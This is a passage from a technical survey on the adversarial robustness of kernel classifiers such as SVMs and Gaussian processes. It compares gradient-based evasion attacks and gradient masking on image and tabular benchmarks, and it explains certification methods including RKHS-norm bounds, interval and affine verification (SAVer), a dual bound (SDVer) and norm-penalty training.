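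Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found that kernel width had a much stronger effect, but then found a reason to distrust that result. They attacked Gaussian-kernel support vector machines with up to 30 steps of gradient descent on the score. On MNIST, the attack turned 3s into 4s every time at σ ≈ 7.1, 53% of the time at σ ≈ 3.2 and only 5% of the time at σ = 1. Test accuracy stayed at 99.5% or above. The change could be abrupt. For turning 1s into 2s, the success rate fell from 90% to 36% as σ went from 2.24 to 2.

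A narrow kernel leaves wide, flat regions between the training points, where the slope is almost zero or going downhill leads away from the boundary, as it did for the toy classifier at x = −2. With several classes, lowering the top score may also lower the runner-up's, so the runner-up never overtakes it.

Han and Rubinstein therefore changed the quantity that the attack minimises, from the top score f₁ to the quotient f₁/f₂, where f₂ is the second-highest score. We can see why this helps by letting each score be a single Gaussian bump, centred on x₁ and x₂. The logarithm of the quotient is then

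(‖x − x₂‖² − ‖x − x₁‖²) / (2σ²),

and its gradient is (x₁ − x₂)/σ² everywhere. Going downhill means moving in a straight line in the direction from x₁ to x₂, however flat the scores themselves are.

For the ten-class MNIST models with σ = 1, the attack's success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. It was also 100% at every other width tested, from σ ≈ 7.1 down to 0.22. The successful perturbations changed the pixels by a total of about 18, compared with about 20 for linear support vector machines under the same attack. The narrow kernel had only made the boundary harder to find by gradient descent. Researchers call this gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

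The quotient attack works best when both scores are positive. On USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, the runner-up's score was always negative, and the attack raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%. The 28.8% of attacks that failed could therefore reflect real robustness or another weakness of the attack. Han and Rubinstein say they do not claim that a narrower kernel makes a model robust.

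### Kernel machines against neural networks

The largest comparison so far comes from Yadav and colleagues, who conclude that kernel machines are inherently more robust than neural networks. Their main experiments use three datasets of greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). They trained Laplace and Gaussian kernel machines with the squared, hinge and logistic losses. They compared these with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network called LeNet and, in a separate check, a much larger one called WideResNet. For each type of model they kept the version with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images, so they did not select the kernel machines for robustness.

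Both attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation to a budget ε and take repeated gradient steps to increase the cross-entropy loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 100 steps of fixed size, while the other attack is the component of AutoAttack that adapts its step size. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and the table reports it for PGD.

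| Model | FashionMNIST, ε = 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, ε = 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Laplace ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplace support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
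| Laplace logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines have a large advantage and lose almost no clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). On KMNIST, however, both convolutional networks beat every kernel machine in the table at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the Laplace machines overtake them only at larger budgets.

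The most striking result is for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST. At 40/255 it keeps 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for a LeNet and 20.1% for a fully connected network that both had adversarial training, meaning that the training procedure attacked its own examples and fitted the attacked versions. The networks trained against perturbations of 16/255, so this test goes 2.5 times beyond what they had prepared for. Gaussian ridge regression keeps only 12.5% at the same budget. The kernel family is the same in both cases, so the result can't be a general property of Gaussian kernels. (For the Gaussian support vector machine, the main text gives 16.2% where the appendix has 3.89%.)

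Yadav and colleagues also compared attack distances image by image on 423 KMNIST images. For the median image, the attack distance was nearly twice as large under kernel logistic regression as under either adversarially trained network.

The robust models are less accurate on unperturbed images. Gaussian logistic regression reaches 87.0% clean accuracy on FashionMNIST, 3.6 points below LeNet and 6.6 below WideResNet. Recursive feature machines, which repeatedly retrain a kernel machine and stretch the input space along the directions in which its scores change most, show a similar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On SVHN, colour photographs of house numbers, this feature learning raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian machine from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

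Kernel machines have less of an advantage on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify. Yadav and colleagues tested five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, and kernel machines beat the fully connected networks on four of them, by up to 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines against ℓ2 attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks. These results fit the short attack distances from 2015, but they conflict with Yadav and colleagues' statement that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

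Results on tabular data were also mixed. The attack, CaFA, keeps altered records plausible, for instance by making them satisfy known relations between columns. The percentages below are for a budget of 0.03, after CaFA has enforced these constraints.

| Data set | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 38.1 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
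| Bank marketing | 80.8 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Adult (census income) | 61.3 | 45.4 | 33.7 |

Yadav and colleagues report that the kernel machines have an advantage on every data set except Adult. At this budget, though, only one of the two kernel models beats the network on each of the other data sets, and which one does so varies by data set.

### Why rough and narrow kernels can beat their certificates

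The norm certificate favours wide, smooth kernels if the normalised margin stays the same, but Yadav and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they varied the kernel in ridge regression. Robust accuracy fell on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST as they raised the Matérn smoothness ν from 1/2 (Laplace) to infinity (Gaussian), with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. With the Laplace kernel, shorter length scales generally improved robustness against strong attacks but often reduced clean accuracy somewhat. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect of length scale was less regular and depended on the data set.

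The comparison across ν kept the length scale fixed, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of smoothness. Changing ν also changes how strongly near and distant training points count. At a distance of one length scale, the Laplace similarity is 0.37 and the Gaussian similarity is 0.61, while at three length scales they are 0.050 and 0.011.

Even so, a rough kernel can produce exactly the same decision boundary as a smooth one and still receive a much smaller certificate. Take the toy classifier with training points at 0 and 2 and weights +1 and −1, and replace the Gaussian kernel with the Laplace kernel, with ℓ = 1. The similarity of the two points is exp(−2) under both kernels. The scores at the training points, the norm of 1.315 and the normalised margin of 0.658 are therefore all unchanged, and the boundary is still at x = 1. The angle argument gives 0.75 for the Gaussian kernel.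 For the Laplace kernel it gives

−(ℓ/2) ln(1 − ρ²) ≈ 0.28.

The Laplace certificate is smaller because it must hold for every function with this norm and score, including functions with a steep drop next to the input. The trained function has no such drop, so the Laplace results do not contradict any theorem.

Similarly, in the example with 60,000 equidistant points, narrowing the kernel shrank the certified radius but moved the true boundary much farther away. With a very narrow kernel, the closest training point outweighs all the others, so a classifier that interpolates the labels behaves like the nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier's certified radii at MNIST training images should be large, so some of the benefit of narrow kernels could well be real.

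But a narrow kernel also flattens the score between training points, which is why gradient descent failed in 2017. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a flatter loss landscape might explain why kernel machines are harder to attack. Flatness makes the classifier more robust only if the score margin is large compared with the slope. Far from all training points, both shrink together, so the boundary may be close even though the attack has little gradient to follow.

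The Gaussian machine on SVHN may be an extreme case because its bandwidth was 0.05. If that is in pixel units, two images at distance 3 have a similarity of exp(−1800), which a computer rounds to zero, along with its gradient.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

To check for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues repeated the attacks with SPSA, a black-box method that uses only the model's outputs. It randomly shifts every pixel up or down by a tiny amount, measures how the loss changes, and averages several measurements to estimate the gradient. If SPSA succeeds where PGD fails, the true gradients are misleading.

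This happened with Laplace random-feature classifiers, which replace the kernel with an average over sampled cosine waves. The results below are for 50,000 features on KMNIST.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

Tested with PGD alone, this model would have looked almost as robust at 40/255 as Gaussian logistic regression. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution of the frequencies. Among 50,000 draws in 784 dimensions, the highest frequency is typically more than 10,000 times the median. A few such waves can dominate the gradient, and they oscillate so rapidly that the slope at a point does not indicate the trend a short distance away. SPSA compares outputs at two separated points, so many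 of these oscillations average out. The infinite second moment that rules out a Lipschitz constant for the Laplace feature map therefore also contributes to masking in its sampled version. Gaussian random features have no such tail. PGD was the stronger attack on them, and their robustness rose with the number of features.

SPSA was always weaker than PGD against the exact kernel machines, which Yadav and colleagues take as confirmation that nothing masks the machines' gradients. This is weak confirmation because SPSA estimated each gradient noisily, from 16 random shifts (32 for logistic regression) in 784 dimensions. On KMNIST at 40/255, Laplace ridge regression kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA and 13.5% under PGD. An attack that much weaker could easily also miss adversarial examples that PGD misses.

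The shifts were also very small. For budgets of 1/255 and above, SPSA moved each pixel by 0.001, a total length of 0.028. That is enough to average out the finest ripples of a random-feature model, but too short to reach across a flat region of a kernel with a length scale of 1 or more. In such a region, SPSA and PGD follow practically the same slope.

Both methods also increase the same cross-entropy loss, which suits kernel ridge regression poorly. Suppose the model fits a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the nine others. The cross-entropy gradient then gives nine times as much weight to lowering the top score as to raising any one of the others. An attack can therefore increase the loss by moving away from all the training data, which shrinks every score but may never change their ranking. Han and Rubinstein built the quotient attack to avoid this failure. Yadav and colleagues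 cite Han and Rubinstein's paper for the finding that less smooth kernels resist gradient descent, but they do not list the quotient attack among their attacks.

The model that most needs such a test is Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, the one with 73.4%. The published SPSA table for this type of model covers only FashionMNIST and QMNIST. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces, but a smooth surface can still be too flat to guide an attack. Other limitations they list include the simplicity of their data sets, the restriction to ℓp perturbations on images and the lack of theoretical guarantees. A thesis by Wang (2021), which they describe as the closest work to theirs, found that support vector machines with linear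 and Gaussian kernels were not robust, whereas Yadav and colleagues report that Gaussian machines are robust when properly tuned.

Every robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, because perturbations the attack did not try might still change a prediction. The norm certificate gives no useful lower bound at these budgets. A perturbation of 40/255 in every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 4.4. Even with σ = 4, the widest bandwidth in the search for logistic regression, certifying that radius from the norm would require a normalised margin of 0.84, about 200 times the value in the example with 60,000 equidistant points. For Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, the true robust accuracy at 40/255 could be anywhere from close to zero to 73.4%.

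## Can a tighter certificate be computed for the same classifier?

Even when the RKHS norm guarantees almost nothing, a tighter proof using the same weights and training points may show that a classifier is robust. Some researchers have looked for a tighter bound on the slope, while others bound the score over a region of inputs.

### A slope bound from the partial derivatives

The norm bound treats the slope of f in a direction v as the inner product of f with the derivative of the feature vector k(x, ·). For a Gaussian kernel this derivative has length 1/σ at every x, so the slope is at most ‖f‖/σ. Cranko and colleagues differentiate f instead. The partial derivatives ∂ⱼf also belong to the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel, so by the reproducing property

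‖∇f(x)‖² = Σⱼ ⟨∂ⱼf, k(x, ·)⟩².

The squared slope of f at x is the sum of ⟨∂ᵢf, k(x, ·)⟩² over the input coordinates i. Because the feature vector k(x, ·) has length 1, this sum is at most its maximum over all vectors of length 1, including those that are not the feature vector of any input. That maximum is λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products ⟨∂ᵢf, ∂ⱼf⟩, which has one row and one column per input coordinate. The slope of f therefore never exceeds √λ.

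Cranko and colleagues expect this bound to be tighter because the norm bound can become looser at two steps. It first applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then bounds the kernel distance using its largest ratio to ordinary distance, and the two steps may be exact for different pairs of inputs. But for a Gaussian kernel the second step adds no looseness, since the ratio approaches its largest value, 1/σ, around every input. Each bound then has one source of looseness, and either bound can be the tighter one.

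An exact formula shows when each one wins. For f = Σ αᵣ k(xᵣ, ·) and a unit direction v, the squared RKHS norm of the derivative of f along v is

‖f‖²/σ² − (1/σ⁴) Σ αᵣαₛ ⟨v, xᵣ − xₛ⟩² k(xᵣ, xₛ),

and λ is the largest value of this expression over all v. Pairs of training points with weights of the same sign lower it, and pairs with opposite signs raise it. For two positive points at 0 and 2 with σ = 1, the eigenvalue bound on the slope is 1.09, the norm bound is 1.51 and the true maximum is 0.64. For the toy classifier, whose weights are +1 and −1, the eigenvalue bound is 1.68, which is worse than the norm bound of 1.315. The certified radius at x = 0 falls from 0.66 to 0.52. Since both bounds are valid, we can always use the smaller one.

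The eigenvalue bound does better in the published comparison, but for the Gaussian kernel the advantage seems to come from a constant. Cranko and colleagues plotted both bounds for random classifiers, each built from 100 MNIST images. The differences between 100 images span at most 99 of the 784 dimensions. The sum in the formula is zero in any direction perpendicular to all these differences, so √λ is at least ‖f‖/σ. The exact eigenvalue bound therefore can't be tighter than the correct norm bound for any of these classifiers.

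It can, however, beat the norm bound with the constant that Cranko and colleagues state, which is 1 instead of 1/σ at any bandwidth σ above 1. The plot's axes run to 30, which is consistent with a constant of 1. The norms of such random functions should lie between about 7 and 25, and dividing them by σ, which was above 3 here, would bring them all below 9. The plot also shows an advantage for a five-layer inverse kernel, built from 1/(2 − ⟨x, y⟩), but this argument doesn't apply to that kernel.

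### Why a sampled bound is only probably valid

For kernels with no exact formula for the inner products of the partial derivatives ∂ⱼf, Cranko and colleagues estimate them with the Nyström method. They draw a set of inputs, called landmarks, and evaluate the partial derivatives there. These values determine the projection of each ∂ⱼf onto the span of the landmarks' feature vectors, and the inner products of the projections replace the true ones.

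A projection is never longer than the original, so the estimate of λ is never too large and is usually too small, which could produce false certificates. The estimate needs a limit on its error, and in general the required number of landmarks grows exponentially with the input dimension. (So does the number of random inputs needed if one simply measures the slope at each of them.)

Product kernels, which multiply one factor per coordinate, need far fewer landmarks. Only the diagonal of the table has to be estimated, and this can be done one coordinate at a time. Cranko and colleagues prove that for the Gaussian and periodic kernels, the number of landmarks needed for an error of ε in λ grows like 1/ε² and only logarithmically with the dimension. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of landmarks, so one unlucky draw could invalidate every certificate for the model.

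This risk is avoidable with the Gaussian kernel. Cranko and colleagues estimate the diagonal because its inner products generally differ from the mixed derivative of the kernel. For a shift-invariant kernel such as the Gaussian, however, the two are equal, because differentiating in y is the same as differentiating in x with the sign reversed. The formula above therefore gives the whole table exactly.

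For the earlier example of 60,000 equidistant points, 4σ apart with arbitrary labels, the exact eigenvalue bound is 0.3% larger than the norm bound, so the certified radius stays at 0.0041σ. Even the exact global slope would certify a radius of at most 0.079σ for these points, so certifying a larger radius requires a proof restricted to the neighbourhood of the input.

### Running the classifier on intervals

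Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, evaluate the classifier on a set of inputs instead of a single one. Their program, SAVer, uses abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of software. It replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could reach and carries these ranges through every addition, multiplication and exponential. If the final range of the score is entirely on one side of zero, no allowed perturbation changes the class. Otherwise the input remains undecided.

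If the toy classifier's input moves by up to 0.5 from x = 0, its distance to the negative training point at 2 stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so its similarity to that point stays between 0.044 and 0.325. Its similarity to the positive point at 0 stays between 0.882 and 1. The score is therefore at least 0.882 − 0.325 ≈ 0.558, which is positive, so the prediction cannot change.

With two training points, this simple calculation certifies radii of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at the inputs −2, 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The last three are the exact distances to the boundary. Even the exact local slope certified only 0.33 at −2 and 0.76 at 0. Intervals do better here because they bound the similarities directly instead of using the slope.

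Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds when many similarities have to cancel, because it uses the worst value for each occurrence of a variable separately. For x between −c and c, it gives x − x a range of −2c to 2c instead of zero. In a kernel classifier, every pixel occurs once for each support vector (a training point with a non-zero weight). Suppose that a positive training point is very close to the negative one at 2, with equal and opposite weight. Together they contribute almost nothing to the score, but interval arithmetic gives their contribution a range of −0.28 to 0.28.

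### One Gaussian term in affine form

To keep the cancellation, SAVer also represents each quantity by an affine form, a linear function of the unknown pixel changes plus an error term. We can work out the affine form of the similarity to the training point at 2 by hand, again for x = 0 and changes of up to 0.5.

1. Write the input as 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1.
2. The difference from the training point is −2 + 0.5e.
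3. Its square is 4 − 2e + 0.25e². The last part lies between 0 and 0.25, so the square is 4.125 − 2e, with an error of at most 0.125.
4. Multiplying by −1/2 gives the exponent, −2.0625 + e, with an error of at most 0.0625. It lies between −3.125 and −1.
5. Over this range the exponential of u stays within 0.041 of the line 0.480 + 0.152u. Inserting the exponent gives a similarity of 0.165 + 0.152e, with an error of at most 0.050.

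On its own, this result is worse than the interval, because it allows values from −0.04 to 0.37 even though a similarity can't be negative. But it includes the fact that the similarity rises as x increases. If we subtract the nearly identical similarity of the neighbouring training point, the linear parts cancel and only the two errors remain. The pair then contributes between −0.10 and 0.10, a range about a third as wide as the one intervals give.

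Ordinary affine arithmetic adds a new error term for every multiplication and exponential, so at least one per support vector. SAVer uses reduced affine forms, which collect all these errors in a single term, so the form never gets longer. It also runs an interval analysis and keeps the overlap of the two ranges, because neither method always gives the tighter one.

An example from Ranzato and Zanella shows how much the linear part can matter. A quadratic-kernel classifier with four support vectors assigns the point (5, 1) to the positive class, and each coordinate may change by up to 1. Intervals put the score between −9.23 and 12.74, so it could have either sign. Affine forms narrow the range to between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the class can't change.

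We can use the equidistant points to compare SAVer's two ideas with the slope bounds. SAVer works with boxes of pixel values, but both ideas also apply to Euclidean balls. We can bound each similarity by its own range, or approximate each one by its best-fitting straight line over the ball and add up the errors.

| Bound (60,000 points, 4σ apart) | Certified radius at a training point |
|---|---|
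| RKHS norm | 0.0041σ |
| Eigenvalue bound | 0.0041σ |
| Range of each similarity | 0.012σ |
| Proposition 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko | 0.034σ |
| Straight line for each similarity | 0.11σ |
| Exact local slope | 0.64σ |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.91σ |

The straight lines certify a radius 27 times the one from the norm, because the linear parts cancel as they do in the true score. The remaining loss comes from curvature. Each similarity departs slightly from its line, and the bound adds the 60,000 departures as if none of them cancelled.

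### What SAVer verified on images

Ranzato and Zanella trained support vector machines on up to 60,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They then ran SAVer on the 10,000 test images, excluding misclassified ones (about 3% for the Gaussian kernel on MNIST). Zanella lists the results for the Gaussian kernel on MNIST by ℓ∞ budget ε in a short paper also called *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*.

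| ε | Share verified |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% |
| 0.02 | 99.57% |
| 0.03 | 99.19% |
| 0.04 | 97.27% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% |
| 0.06 | 82.21% |
| 0.07 | 67.76% |
| 0.08 | 48.02% |
| 0.09 | 28.10% |
| 0.10 | 16.38% |

If these shares also exclude misclassified images, certified accuracy is about 96% at ε = 0.03 and 91% at 0.05. An ε of 0.03 is just under 8/255, a common attack size. For comparison, the best average radius that Hein and Andriushchenko certified for a kernel classifier on MNIST converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.002. The models differ, so the improvement isn't due to the proof alone.

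Part of it may come from how the support vector machines handle ten classes. They consist of 45 two-class machines, one for each pair of digits, and each votes for one of its two digits. Each machine is trained on only two digits, so it has at most about a fifth of the training images as support vectors, and fewer errors accumulate. Working directly in ℓ∞ also avoids the loss from converting an ℓ2 radius. SAVer restricts pixels to valid values, so a black pixel can only become brighter, which halves the width of its range.

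Voting also loses precision. When SAVer can't decide one of the 45 contests, it has to allow for either digit winning the vote. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two inputs. Class 1 wins the overall vote at both inputs, but it loses to class 5 at one and to class 4 at the other. An analysis that records only which classes can win each contest finds that class 1 is sure of just two votes, while class 5 could have four. The prediction is safe, but the analysis can't prove it, even though its result for every contest is exact.

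For a degree-9 polynomial kernel on the first 100 MNIST test images, SAVer verified 98.9% at ε = 0.01 and 96.7% at ε = 0.03. Judging by the percentages, about 90 images remained for this kernel after the misclassified ones were removed. For the Gaussian kernel, SAVer verified every image in this sample at both values of ε. Ranzato and Zanella also report that the Gaussian kernel had the highest verified share of all their kernels, and that robustness was harder to prove on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST.

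The method works for any perturbation that limits each pixel to a range of values. Ranzato and Zanella also tested an attack that can set the pixels in a frame around the border to any values. SAVer again verified far fewer Fashion-MNIST images than MNIST digits, probably because clothes often reach the edge of the picture and digits seldom do.

Machines trained on more images had lower verified shares. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, which they say made the classifier more sensitive to perturbations. But more training images also bring more support vectors, which increase SAVer's error, so part of the drop may come from that error rather than from more fragile machines. The results don't include an attack on the same machines, so it isn't clear how many of the images SAVer left undecided at ε = 0.10 were vulnerable.

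### A dual bound

A later verifier showed that some of the inputs SAVer left undecided are robust. In *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) look for the lowest score the predicted class can reach within the allowed box. If this minimum is positive, the prediction is safe. Finding it exactly is too hard in general, so their program, SDVer, computes a lower bound.

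SDVer first rewrites the classifier as a neural network. For a Gaussian kernel, one layer subtracts every support vector from the input pixel by pixel and squares the differences. The next layer adds up the squares for each support vector and applies the exponential, and the output is the weighted sum of the results. With 10,000 support vectors and 784 pixels, the first layer has 7.84 million units.

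Equations link each layer of the network to the one before. SDVer removes these equations and adds a penalty to the objective for each one, equal to a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails to hold. Each unit's value can then be optimised separately within a known range, so the minimisation splits into one-dimensional problems that are easy to solve. The penalty is zero when the equations hold, and removing them only enlarges the set of allowed values, so the result is a lower bound on the true minimum for any choice of multipliers. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximise this bound.

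With all multipliers at zero, each unit takes its worst value independently, and the bound equals the interval bound. Good multipliers penalize differences between the input values used for different units. For the two nearly coincident training points with opposite weights, intervals gave a lower bound of −0.28 on the contribution, and affine forms gave −0.10. The best dual bound is about −0.08, while the true value is practically zero. The dual bound is still somewhat loose because SDVer separates the squaring from the exponential, as well as one support vector from another.

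Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on four two-class problems, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. Two pairs of classes were easy to tell apart (the digits 0 and 1, and ankle boots and bags) and two were similar (the digits 4 and 9, and shirts and coats).

| Kernel | SDVer's verified share compared with SAVer's |
|---|---|
| Linear | The same on all four problems |
| Polynomial, degree 2 or 3 | The same or slightly higher |
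| Gaussian | Higher on all four, significantly so on both digit problems |

The agreement on linear kernels is expected, because interval arithmetic is already exact for a two-class linear machine. The improvement was greatest with the Gaussian kernel, whose terms combine a square and an exponential. However, the comparison is small and covers only two-class machines. Extending SDVer to ten classes would require combining 45 pairwise results, which would introduce the loss from voting that SAVer also has.

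SDVer improves the multipliers step by step, and Liu and colleagues allowed up to 10.35 million steps per input. The bound is valid at every step, so stopping early is safe. Liu and colleagues used a graphics processor and acknowledge that SDVer is no faster than SAVer.

### Splitting the region

Dividing the region into smaller pieces and certifying each one separately can tighten any of these regional bounds. For the toy classifier at −2, intervals certify a radius of 1, although the boundary is 3 away. Certifying a radius of 2.9 requires covering every input from −4.9 to 0.9, which we can split into three pieces at −2.95 and −1. Within each piece, the largest distance to the positive training point is less than the smallest distance to the negative one, so the score is positive throughout.

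A branch-and-bound method computes a bound for the whole region and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the region into pieces. It drops every piece that it proves safe and continues with the rest. As the pieces shrink, the bounds approach the true scores, so undecided pieces eventually remain only near a decision boundary. However, the number of pieces can grow too large to check. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so a practical method has to split only the few coordinates that matter most.

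Blaas, Patane and colleagues (2020) apply branch and bound to Gaussian process classifiers, with guarantees that hold in a ball around one test input. These classifiers treat the unknown score function as random and report the probability of each class. Their average score after training is a weighted sum of similarities, as in any kernel classifier. A logistic function turns scores into probabilities, and uncertainty about the score moves the probability closer to one half. Cardelli and colleagues (2019) earlier bounded the probability that some point near a test input has a significantly different prediction.

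### Changes to a few inputs, anywhere

In *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) instead prove bounds for an attacker who can set a small number of input coordinates to any allowed value, as with stickers on a road sign or a few words in a spam message. A certified ℓ2 radius offers little protection against this attack. Switching one pixel from black to white moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 1, so even a radius of 1.5, about the most that the closest MNIST classes allow, covers arbitrary changes to only two pixels.

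Smith and colleagues bound the number of coordinates an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. They call a prediction confident if its score is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of scores at the training points. Fixed thresholds would be misleading because stronger regularisation shrinks all scores, which could make the thresholds unreachable without making the classifier safer.

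The calculation is easy for a linear classifier. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 1, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the two thresholds are 4 apart. Changing one coordinate can move the score by at most 3 and changing two can move it by at most 5, so the attacker must change at least two. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect of one coordinate depends on the values of all the others. Smith and colleagues therefore bound the largest change over the whole input domain, and they cut the domain into slices to tighten the bound. For data with many coordinates, they first project the problem to fewer dimensions.

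The guarantee covers every future input without further computation, except those that the classifier gave a low-confidence prediction from the start. It also leaves out the uncertainty about the score. This is safe, because that uncertainty only moves probabilities towards one half, but it makes the bound looser. Smith and colleagues describe the result as "arguably still quite loose" and say that it depends on several tricks. One that helped a great deal was replacing the training set with a small number of representative points. Their experiments used up to 30, which may be too few for complex data. The method is also limited to two classes and to kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs.

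### Soundness, cost and scale

| Method | Perturbations covered | Strength of the proof | Work for each new input | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm or exact eigenvalue bound | ℓ2 | Certain | Class scores only | Any model whose double sums are affordable |
| Eigenvalue bound with Nyström | ℓ2 | Holds with probability 1 − δ | Class scores only | 100 random functions in the comparison of bounds |
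| SAVer | Any range for each pixel | Certain, including rounding | About 0.42 seconds | 10,000 images, ten classes |
| SDVer | ℓ∞ | Certain in exact arithmetic | Up to 10.35 million steps | 100 images per dataset, two classes |
| Smith and colleagues | Number of changed coordinates | Certain, for confident predictions | None | Two classes, up to 30 representative points |

A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so a score computed as slightly above zero may really be slightly below it. Summing over thousands of support vectors can introduce many such rounding errors. SAVer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its proofs apply to the exact score. A certificate from the norm could include a similar allowance for rounding, though a simple implementation would leave it out.

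SAVer's running time barely depends on ε, but it grows linearly with the number of support vectors and slightly faster than linearly with the number of pixels. Interval arithmetic alone takes a few milliseconds per image. Each run returns yes or undecided for a single ε, whereas a slope bound gives a radius directly. We can find the largest ε that SAVer can verify by bisection. Ten runs locate it to within 0.0001 in the range from 0 to 0.1 and take about four seconds per image, or roughly 12 hours for the whole MNIST test set on one processor.

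## Does training for smoothness enlarge the certified radius?

A better proof can enlarge the certified radius of a fixed classifier. Training can instead change the classifier by penalising scores that change quickly. The oldest such penalty is on the RKHS norm, and it is equivalent to a defence against an attacker who changes feature vectors instead of inputs.

### What the norm penalty defends against

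Suppose an attacker can add any vector u of length at most ε to the feature vector of a training point x with label y. This changes the score by ⟨f, u⟩. The most harmful u is parallel to f and moves the score by ε‖f‖ in the wrong direction, so the largest hinge loss the attacker can cause is

max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖f‖).

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training against such an attacker can be the same problem as training with a norm penalty. According to Bietti and colleagues, the result holds for the hinge loss when the data are non-separable, meaning no allowed classifier gets every training point right. It extends to kernels if the attacker can use the whole ball of radius ε in the RKHS.

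The role of non-separability is easiest to see when the attacker has a single budget C for the combined length of all perturbations. A perturbation of length t raises the loss of one point by at most t‖f‖, so the total loss rises by at most C‖f‖. The attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on a misclassified point, where any further drop in the score adds to the loss in full. Non-separable data always contain such a point, so for every f the worst-case total loss is

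Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + C‖f‖.

This is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty. (The usual penalty is the squared norm, which yields the same classifiers at different penalty strengths.)

A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points, so the condition normally fails for this kernel. If some classifier's smallest normalised margin exceeds the budget C, scaling up that classifier's score brings the worst-case loss to zero, while the penalty keeps growing.

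The norm certificate covers the feature-space attacker. A classifier without an offset withstands every feature perturbation shorter than its normalised margin ρ. The hard-margin support vector machine minimises ‖f‖ while giving every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so it maximises the smallest ρ in the training set. For the 60,000 equidistant points with arbitrary labels, the interpolating classifier is also the hard-margin classifier, so no function in the RKHS can have a norm certificate above 0.0041σ at all 60,000 points.

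A stronger penalty can enlarge the radius by misclassifying some of the training points. One example is a Gaussian kernel classifier with σ = 1, trained by kernel ridge regression on positive examples at −0.2 and 0.2 and one at 0 that is mislabelled as negative.

| Ridge penalty λ | Score at 0.2 | RKHS norm | Certified radius, σρ | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 71.4 | 0.014 | 0.059 |
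| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.49 | 0.64 | No boundary |

With the penalty, the classifier no longer fits the mislabelled point, and its score is positive everywhere. The score at 0.2 falls to a third of its previous value, but the norm falls 146-fold, so the certified radius grows. If the point at 0 had been labelled correctly, the classifier with the larger radius would have misclassified it. For the toy classifier and the equidistant points, the ridge penalty multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so no certified radius changes.

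### From feature vectors back to inputs

For the Gaussian kernel, the ball of radius ε around the feature vector of x contains the feature vector of every input within σ√(−2 ln(1 − ε²/2)) of x. A defence against the feature-space attacker therefore also works against an attacker who changes inputs by up to this distance. The reverse is false, because most vectors in the ball are not the feature vector of any input.

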